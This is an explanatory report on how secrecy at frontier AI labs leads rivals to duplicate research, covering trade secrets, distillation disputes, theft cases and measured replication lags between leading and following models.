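# Duplicated research at secretive AI labs and its effect on racing

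## What AI labs keep secret and what their rivals then do

Duplicated research is research that one organisation pays for after another has already done it. It occurs in any industry where companies keep secrets. In artificial intelligence, it mainly concerns frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These labs work on very similar problems with very similar hardware, and since about 2023 they have disclosed less and less about their methods. A lab that learns of or suspects a rival's advance has to find the method itself or do without it.

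### What goes into a frontier model

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. To do all this, a company needs compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips), training data, algorithms (the design of the model and the procedure that trains it), and many experiments to find out which data and algorithms work.

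*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates spending to performance with a formula that, slightly simplified, is p = A(H(i)). Here i is the amount a company spends on training compute, H converts dollars into computing operations, A converts operations into performance, and p is the resulting performance, provided there is enough data. Rivals can learn a good deal about i and H. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, and outsiders can estimate training compute even when a lab doesn't disclose it, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index.

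Most of the secrets are in A, and A is worth a lot. Between 2012 and 2022, by the figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. A company shut out of nine months of such progress would have had to buy twice the compute to keep level. (Nobody was shut out to that degree, since much of the progress appeared in published papers.)

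Labs can keep only part of their data work secret. Much of the raw text comes from the public internet, where anyone can collect it, but a lab can hide how it decides what to throw away, in what proportions to mix the rest, and what to pay people to write. Stanford HAI's index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The index credits this to pruning, deduplicating and curating the data alone, though "alone" may be too strong. OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its recipes, but a frontier lab with an equally good one would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

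Experiments are the easiest to conceal. Before a large training run, a lab tests changes on small models, keeps the ones that help and drops the rest. A rival can question the finished model, time its answers and guess at its size, but the model contains almost no trace of the dropped ideas.

### Methods and progress

Method secrecy means withholding how a lab obtained a result, including the training recipe, the data mix and the failed attempts. The standard example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam where it scored in around the top tenth of test takers. It also disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the neural-network design behind most language models), that the training data was partly public and partly licensed, and that human feedback had shaped the final version. It gave no details of the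 model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety.

Progress secrecy means withholding how far a lab has got, for instance that an unreleased model exists or what it can do. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is an extreme example. It has released no models, papers or products, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, and a launch rumoured for August 2026 never came. Its competitors cannot tell whether it is well ahead on something or has very little to show.

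A lab can keep its methods secret without hiding its progress, and vice versa. In 2023 OpenAI advertised its progress but hid its methods, so its rivals knew what they had to match but had to work out how. Safe Superintelligence's rivals do not know whether it has made any progress for them to match. Larger labs also hide their progress, to a lesser degree, when they use a new model internally for some months before announcing it.

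### How publication narrowed

For most of the 2010s, the AI groups inside large companies published much as university departments do. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that technology companies drew academics away with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020. Its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, architecture and main training settings, although the company kept the trained model private and sold access to it.

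The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led top firms to start asking employees to keep their results to themselves. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the man "looked at me like I was crazy". The GPT-4 report came four months after ChatGPT. By early 2024, Anthropic's position was that it would publish its safety research and hold back findings about capabilities.

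Google DeepMind restricted publication later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of papers there, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the embargo applied to work the company considered strategic. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". Management blocked some papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. All of these accounts go back to the same newspaper article, so they amount to one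 piece of evidence, though a fairly good one.

A six-month embargo on a paper is much milder than never publishing it. It leads to duplication only when rivals look for the method within those six months, because afterwards they can read the paper.

By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. The two years' scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, changed the set of companies, and had to gather the information themselves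 for six of the 13. But some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some labs still publish research. *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?*, an essay from March 2026, counts more than 175 Google DeepMind papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It also points to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which has explained parts of its engineering in detail. But a count of papers is little help in judging whether they include the few most valuable methods. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti in 2024 that big companies still published a lot but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked.

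A company can also release a model without disclosing how it was made. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all offered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but Wan and colleagues gave the three an average score of 30, below the mean for all companies.

AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, together produced only one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025, according to a preprint described in an article that the blog (Roughly) Daily reprinted. This is weaker evidence of secrecy at frontier labs than it seems, because most unicorns do not train frontier models and the category leaves out Google and Meta, whose shares trade publicly.

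### Why trade secrets and not patents

To get a patent, an inventor publishes how the invention works, and in return the state bars everyone else from using it for about twenty years, including people who later find it on their own. A trade secret requires no filing or disclosure. The law protects it for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but only against theft and breach of confidence, so a rival who works out the same thing independently may use it freely.

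Patents are a poor way to protect a training recipe. A lab would have to publish the recipe to patent it, and would then have little means of catching rivals who used it inside their own data centres. American courts are also wary of patents on abstract ideas and mathematical procedures, and nobody can patent a list of things that did not work. Google holds a US patent on the Transformer, but this did not stop OpenAI and other labs from building on the design.

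A patent can also take years to obtain, and a recipe may not stay valuable that long. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Texas case in which one developer of self-driving trucks accused another, founded by its former chief executive, of taking its technology. The claimed secrets included methods for labelling the road data used to teach the trucks to drive. Brown worries that costly know-how of this kind can lose much of its value without leaking, because the next generation of machine learning has less use for it. An owner who expects this would value a patent's twenty years of protection little more than two years of it.

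Lawyers interviewed for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, an article by the legal news service Law360, describe the same preference. They attribute the growth of trade secret suits to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other legal protection for AI technology. This evidence comes from people who bring these cases, and hard figures on how labs divide their inventions between patents and secrets are lacking.

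Whether a leading lab patents a method or keeps it secret affects how much research its rivals duplicate. A rival could not lawfully use a patented method without a licence, even if it found the method independently, so it would have little reason to look. If the method is a trade secret, a rival that finds it independently may use it, which makes the search worth funding.

### Three kinds of duplication

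Some secret methods still reach rivals, either when staff change employers or through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Otherwise, a rival that wants the method has to find it independently. Suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions, only one of which works, and testing each costs $1 million. Lab A tests them in random order and finds the right one after 5.5 tests on average. If A publishes, lab B pays for only one test, to get the method running on its own systems. If A keeps the method secret, B also needs 5.5 tests on average, so it spends an average of $4.5 million more to repeat A's search.

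Blind rediscovery is finding a method without knowing that anyone else has made it work. B has to do the search itself without knowing whether any of the ten solutions works, so it may give up after four. The repetition does have some value. When two labs find the same method separately, it probably works for general reasons rather than because of a quirk in one lab's code. And because B has not seen A's answer, it may find an eleventh solution that is better.

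Informed reproduction is finding a method after seeing that a rival has the result, without being told how. The second lab knows that a method exists, and often roughly where to look. In the GPT-4 report, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It gave the form of the curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. It withheld the engineering that made large runs so predictable, and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. A competitor who read this still had most of the work to do, but could start it with confidence. The remaining search is wasted effort, but it can test the leader's claim, since a capable lab that tries hard and fails has some reason to doubt the original result.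 It can also turn up a more efficient way to get the same result.

A repeated dead end is a failed approach that one lab tries because another lab did not disclose that it had failed. Dead ends can occur during a rediscovery or a reproduction, and also on problems that nobody ever solves. In the example, B tries 4.5 failing ideas on average, and A has already tried half of them. This assumes that the two labs choose their order independently. Researchers who trained at the same universities and read the same papers will probably rank the ten ideas similarly, in which case nearly all of B's failures are repeats.

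Failures are also the results a company has least reason to announce. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, though that work did not necessarily involve failed training ideas. When a second lab repeats a failed experiment, the work can still be useful. Another failure suggests that the problem was the idea and not the first lab's code, and occasionally the second attempt succeeds because the first had a bug or too little compute.

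Duplicated experiments can confirm each other only for someone who sees both results. If two labs run the same failed experiment and neither discloses it, the industry has paid for the experiment twice, and each lab still has only its own result to go on.

### What is in dispute

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks the retreat from open research is slowing the growth of AI capabilities. In an interview for *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he said that shortages of memory chips are slowing the field too, and that slower might be better. Employees of top labs have tended to tell Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because people move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Neither side estimated the size of the effect. If a lab's budget is fixed, duplication slows progress because money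 spent rediscovering an old method can't be spent on finding a new one. But budgets are not fixed, and a lab that can keep its discoveries to itself may decide to spend more on making them.

Duplicated research may also use up resources that safety research needs. Both require skilled researchers and research compute, the computing power a lab uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. Ending the duplication would free some of each, but labs might not use any of it for safety.

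The third question is whether duplication and the secrecy behind it intensify racing. Racing means speeding up capability research or taking less care because a rival might get there first. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises labs that keep capability research private, arguing that publishing it feeds an arms race, which the author expects to end in human extinction. On that view, the wasted effort is justified. The opposing concern is that a lab that cannot see what its rivals have will assume they are ahead and hurry.

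## How withheld methods reach rivals

Lab employees told Albergotti that their research might as well be public, because colleagues who change jobs take what they know to rivals. Methods also get out through gossip, published papers, finished products and theft, and a rival can train its own model on the answers of the leading lab's model. Most of these leaks are partial. A lab that hears an idea works still has to get it working, and training on a model's answers doesn't show a rival how the leading lab built it.

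### Announcements and products

When a lab announces a result, it shows rivals that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with little compute can stay close to the leaders, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first ran it. Rivals then assign people to reproduce the result, as several labs did after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers).

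Announcements usually come with a few technical hints, and even vague ones save rivals money. In the earlier example of ten candidate solutions at $1 million a test, secrecy costs lab B an extra $4.5 million on average. If a hint rules out five of the ten, the average extra cost falls to $2 million.

The academics who tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had hints of this kind. According to Epoch AI, they knew that one network did the whole job, what sort of data went into it and roughly what its main parts were. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measure DeepMind had trained it to reduce, or the training tricks. They worked out substitutes for all of these and got fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy without matching it.

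Rivals can also learn from the product itself. Epoch AI, for instance, infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. An open-weight model reveals its whole architecture, and anyone can run experiments on it. The developer's data mix and failed experiments usually stay secret.

A rival can also match an old capability by waiting, without learning anything from the lab that developed it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips got cheaper and algorithms got better. A secret method for reaching that accuracy cheaply would have lost nearly all its value in those four years even if it never leaked. But the same improvements let a rich lab buy more performance with the same budget, so a rival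 that waits only catches up to the leader's earlier performance.

### People and gossip

An engineer who changes employer brings knowledge that can't be learned from a product. She knows which ideas her old team dropped and why, and which settings looked unimportant but made a large training run fail. Hiring is therefore the best legal way to avoid repeating another lab's dead ends. Its main limit is that each engineer knows only part of the work, and her knowledge goes out of date after she leaves.

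Trade secret law only partly prevents methods from spreading when employees change labs. California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. An engineer who leaves may not take files, but her former employer will find it very hard to stop her from using her general skill and experience at a competitor.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested the boundary when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say whether the recruiter had told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and let xAI try again. In June she dismissed it for good. xAI had not shown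 that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew this might have happened, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The part of the June ruling most useful to other labs is Lin's holding that asking a recruit about past work in a job interview is not the same as encouraging theft, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In comments on the February ruling, published on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's website, litigator Sarah Tishler explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI itself received and used the secrets. Lin never had to decide whether the departing employees took anything. Her rulings therefore reveal little about how much xAI's rivals learned, but they suggest that a company that loses staff will struggle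 to win damages from the new employer without direct evidence.

Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions between leading labs and those behind, and that the richest labs can pay the most. Hiring therefore does not mainly help the labs that are behind. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A small lab's best idea may well reach a large lab sooner than the other way around.

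Gossip is harder to trace. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and talks to lab employees constantly, says that researchers he doesn't know through safety work occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets. A remark at a party can reveal that some approach has started to work, but it is unlikely to include all the settings needed to repeat it, and the listener cannot easily tell whether the rumour is true. A rival that hears such gossip usually still has to work out the method itself, but it has a better idea of what to try.

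### How distillation works and what it saves

To distil a rival's model, a lab collects a large set of prompts in the areas where it wants its own model to improve. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It filters out bad answers, for instance by running any code they contain, and trains its own model, the student, to produce the rest. In the strict sense, distillation means training the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, but an outsider normally sees only the words in the teacher's answers and has to train on those.

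Distillation can work with quite little data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The table gives the percentage scores that Epoch AI lists for these smaller models on AIME and the easier MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second column counts only the parameters a model uses for each token.

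| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model distilled from R1 has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters. It scores 13 points lower than R1 on MATH and 51 points lower on AIME, so the MATH results alone understate how much performance is lost in copying R1.

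The estimate of compute saved varies just as much with the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only by several times for a given GPQA score. Its evidence on broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller "mini" version only 56% of the time, though the small model does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several times the compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap between two labs but not close it.

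A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs falls short of the teacher for several reasons. Students much smaller than their teachers can't hold all of the same knowledge, and they tend to be weak on factual recall. Labs may also tune a student to score well on particular benchmarks, which makes its scores exaggerate its general ability. And a model that reasons well across many kinds of task usually needs reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and learns from its own successes and failures. A follower lab still has to build the practice problems and software for reinforcement learning, and pay for the training.

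A lab can also block distillation by keeping its best model to itself. When Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026, it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not the methods used to train it. This may be enough for a trailing lab that only wants a good product, and it saves the lab most of the work of finding those methods. A lab that wants to overtake the model's developer has to find out how to train a better model, and the original model's answers contain little about that.

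### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly on coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, on coding, computer use and vision. It attributed just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These were mostly on reasoning, and some had Claude grade answers for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

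Anthropic said that it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these labs and used the findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China that it already supported. But OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security.

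Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. It agrees with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, by contrast, are about a fifth as many as the examples it used to distil R1. They could have helped with particular skills but can hardly explain the quality of DeepSeek's models.

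By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger totals, from campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. According to Lawfare, it had earlier told US lawmakers of 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. These totals include more than prompts designed for training. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had kept at least some of the answers as training material.

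In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than Anthropic, describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models, and accused the US government of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

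The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model, through false accounts, against the competitor's terms. The accusers have described this conduct in detail, and the ministry's reply does not really address it. The agencies' claim about the "core" of the strategy is harder to accept. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, both of which the agencies accuse, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Companies that could get most of what they needed from Claude's answers would have little reason to do this, although some experiments may have tested how best to use those answers.

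At least one Chinese company, ByteDance, apparently chose not to distill rival models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

Distillation also leaks information in the other direction, because a lab that sends a competitor millions of questions gives that competitor a fairly good idea of what it is working on. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

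### Theft

Theft can give a rival exact designs and complete code, which products and job interviews would not reveal. The best-documented case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he secretly uploaded Google's files while setting up a company in China. The government counted 105 trade secrets in the files, covering how Google designs its AI chips and connects them into supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)*.

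A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria upheld the theft counts. In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

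The Ding case shows that one engineer who wasn't especially skilled at theft could copy valuable files from one of the world's richest technology companies for about a year. It is much weaker evidence that stolen methods have helped a rival lab. Ding took designs for chips and data centres, which a small company would struggle to use without billions of dollars to build them. The jury could convict him of theft without finding that anyone had used the files.

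### Papers from labs that still publish

A published paper is the most complete legal source on a rival's methods. DeepSeek, for example, has published papers describing multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Competitors who read these papers can use the methods without having to discover them, but they learn little about what DeepSeek tried and dropped.

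Published research benefits everyone who reads it, including labs that publish nothing comparable. Epoch AI gives this as one reason to doubt that spillovers, the benefits of one company's research to others that did not pay for it, do much to close the gap between small labs and large ones. A large lab can take a small lab's published idea and run it with ten times the compute.

### How much stays secret

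Epoch AI's figures on MiniMax and Zhipu suggest that followers still need to run many experiments of their own, so these channels probably don't carry everything. Epoch AI also cites an economic study of spillovers in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. That free benefit is substantial, but far smaller than what the company would gain if it could use all of its rivals' research.

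In 2026, Shlegeris tried to measure the value of AI companies' remaining secrets in months. He guessed that access to one company's current private information would be as useful to him as access to all the semi-public information about AI, including rumours, from about 2.5 months in the future. The lab employees he had asked gave a similar median answer. He was not very sure of the figure and wanted someone to do a proper survey.

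The 2.5-month estimate concerns information that helps make AI go well, rather than information that helps build a better model. Shlegeris thinks insiders' most important advantage is knowing how their companies train models to behave safely, and he ranks knowledge of algorithms last. A method that halved the cost of training would be of little use to him but very valuable to a competitor, so 2.5 months may be too low for commercial secrets.

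Part of Shlegeris's evidence that labs have little "secret sauce" is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite less compute and worse data. A commenter objected that the gap is larger than it looks because open-weight developers concentrate on coding and agents, and are more likely to let test questions slip into their training data, which inflates their scores. The same commenter still agreed that the labs have few real secrets and owe most of their lead to compute. Shlegeris conceded in a footnote that open-weight developers have probably distilled a good deal from closed models, in which case their algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest.

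Another commenter argued that someone who could read everything inside a lab would still learn less than someone who could run experiments there. If so, a follower that repeats a rival's work gains some understanding it could not have got by reading, and even a complete leak would not make all of that work unnecessary. A third commenter suggested that insiders can be worse informed than outsiders on some subjects, because people who believe their company already has the answer stop following research elsewhere.

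The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has estimated what share of progress in algorithms would reach secret projects elsewhere under much stricter or much looser rules than today's. If labs published nearly all their research, the group expects the share to be about 67%, rather than 100%, because large datasets would stay inside the data centres. If researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and only approved reports could leave, it expects about 47%. If the researchers had to stay on the site and could not communicate with outsiders, it expects about 14%.

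The group calls these numbers very rough and says that its members are not security experts. Publishing almost everything adds only 20 points to what leaks from the guarded site, whereas confining the researchers removes 33, which the group explains by saying that people can memorise an algorithm and leave with it. No frontier lab confines its staff, so if the estimates are roughly right, a large part of what labs now withhold leaks anyway.

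Leakage on this scale is not new. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The firms said information leaked through channels that AI labs also have, such as departing staff, conversations between engineers, and rivals taking products apart. These figures aren't directly comparable to Shlegeris's 2.5 months, because Mansfield asked when rivals had the information, while Shlegeris asked what it would be worth to someone outside the industry. Mansfield also found that manufacturing processes leaked more slowly than products, because a firm can use a process without showing it to customers. A training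 recipe is similar, since a lab can sell access to a model without showing customers how it was trained.

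## How long rivals have taken to match unpublished advances

The replication lag is the time between one lab showing a capability and another lab matching it. In well-documented cases since 2020, it has ranged from about two weeks to two years, and most measurements from 2026 fall between three and seven months. The lag includes the time a rival needs to decide to compete, find the computing power, train a model and prepare it for release, so these figures don't measure only how well labs keep their secrets.

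### Six cases

The table counts from the leader's public announcement to the rival's.

| Advance | What was public | Closest early match | Lag | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Size, architecture, main settings | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months | Same size, similar scores |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | 80.3 against 90.2 |
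| o1-preview, September 2024 | The general approach, no recipe | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | 12 points short; an update closed the gap in May |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | A product to use and test, no recipe | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 5 months | Slightly ahead |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | A product to use and test, no recipe | Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | About level |
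| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test results; access for selected companies | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 16 days | Close in general ability, well behind at hacking |

GPT-3 took the longest to match, although it was the least secret of the six. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, offered a model of about the same size in August 2021. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, based its settings on OpenAI's paper and worked for 14 months on a model with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Meta's OPT-175B came in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Meta's log of the project covers only about 11 weeks, so most of the two years had probably passed before Meta seriously tried. Not knowing how to build such a model was not the main reason for Meta's delay.

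AlphaFold 2 is the cleanest test of the effect of keeping a method secret, because the academics who built RoseTTAFold could not query AlphaFold 2 or train on its outputs. They published on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published its full method. On a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. The ten-point gap may be roughly the effect of the details DeepMind had not published. It may also be partly due to compute, since Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much as AlphaFold 2.

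How long rivals took to match o1 depends on what counts as a match. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests leading models on benchmarks chosen for each period and combines the scores, with the period's best result on each benchmark set to 100. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview and fell 12.1 points short. A revised R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

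Anthropic may have been much faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour, which it finds plausible, that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent only a small part of that time working out the method, and the rest scaling it up, testing it and turning it into a product.

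The matches for the two rows from late 2025 again come from Cloutier and colleagues. Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.2, though their estimates of its lag range from four to almost seven months, depending on the skill tested. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also matched it to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

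### Did anyone match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. The two models got similar scores on several hacking benchmarks, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated its lead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the scores were so close. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models, and both scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones. It estimated that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90%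 range 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were much closer in general ability. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 161, and the margins of error overlap. OpenAI had therefore nearly matched Mythos Preview overall within 16 days, but GPT-5.5 was still well behind at turning software flaws into working attacks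 when Epoch AI did its analysis in mid-June.

### Average lags

Most attempts to measure an average lag compare the best closed model with the best open-weight one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, but the test was generous, since the open-weight model had to score higher in only 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required it to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months for the period since January 2023.

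Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's figure for hacking is four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. The newest figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

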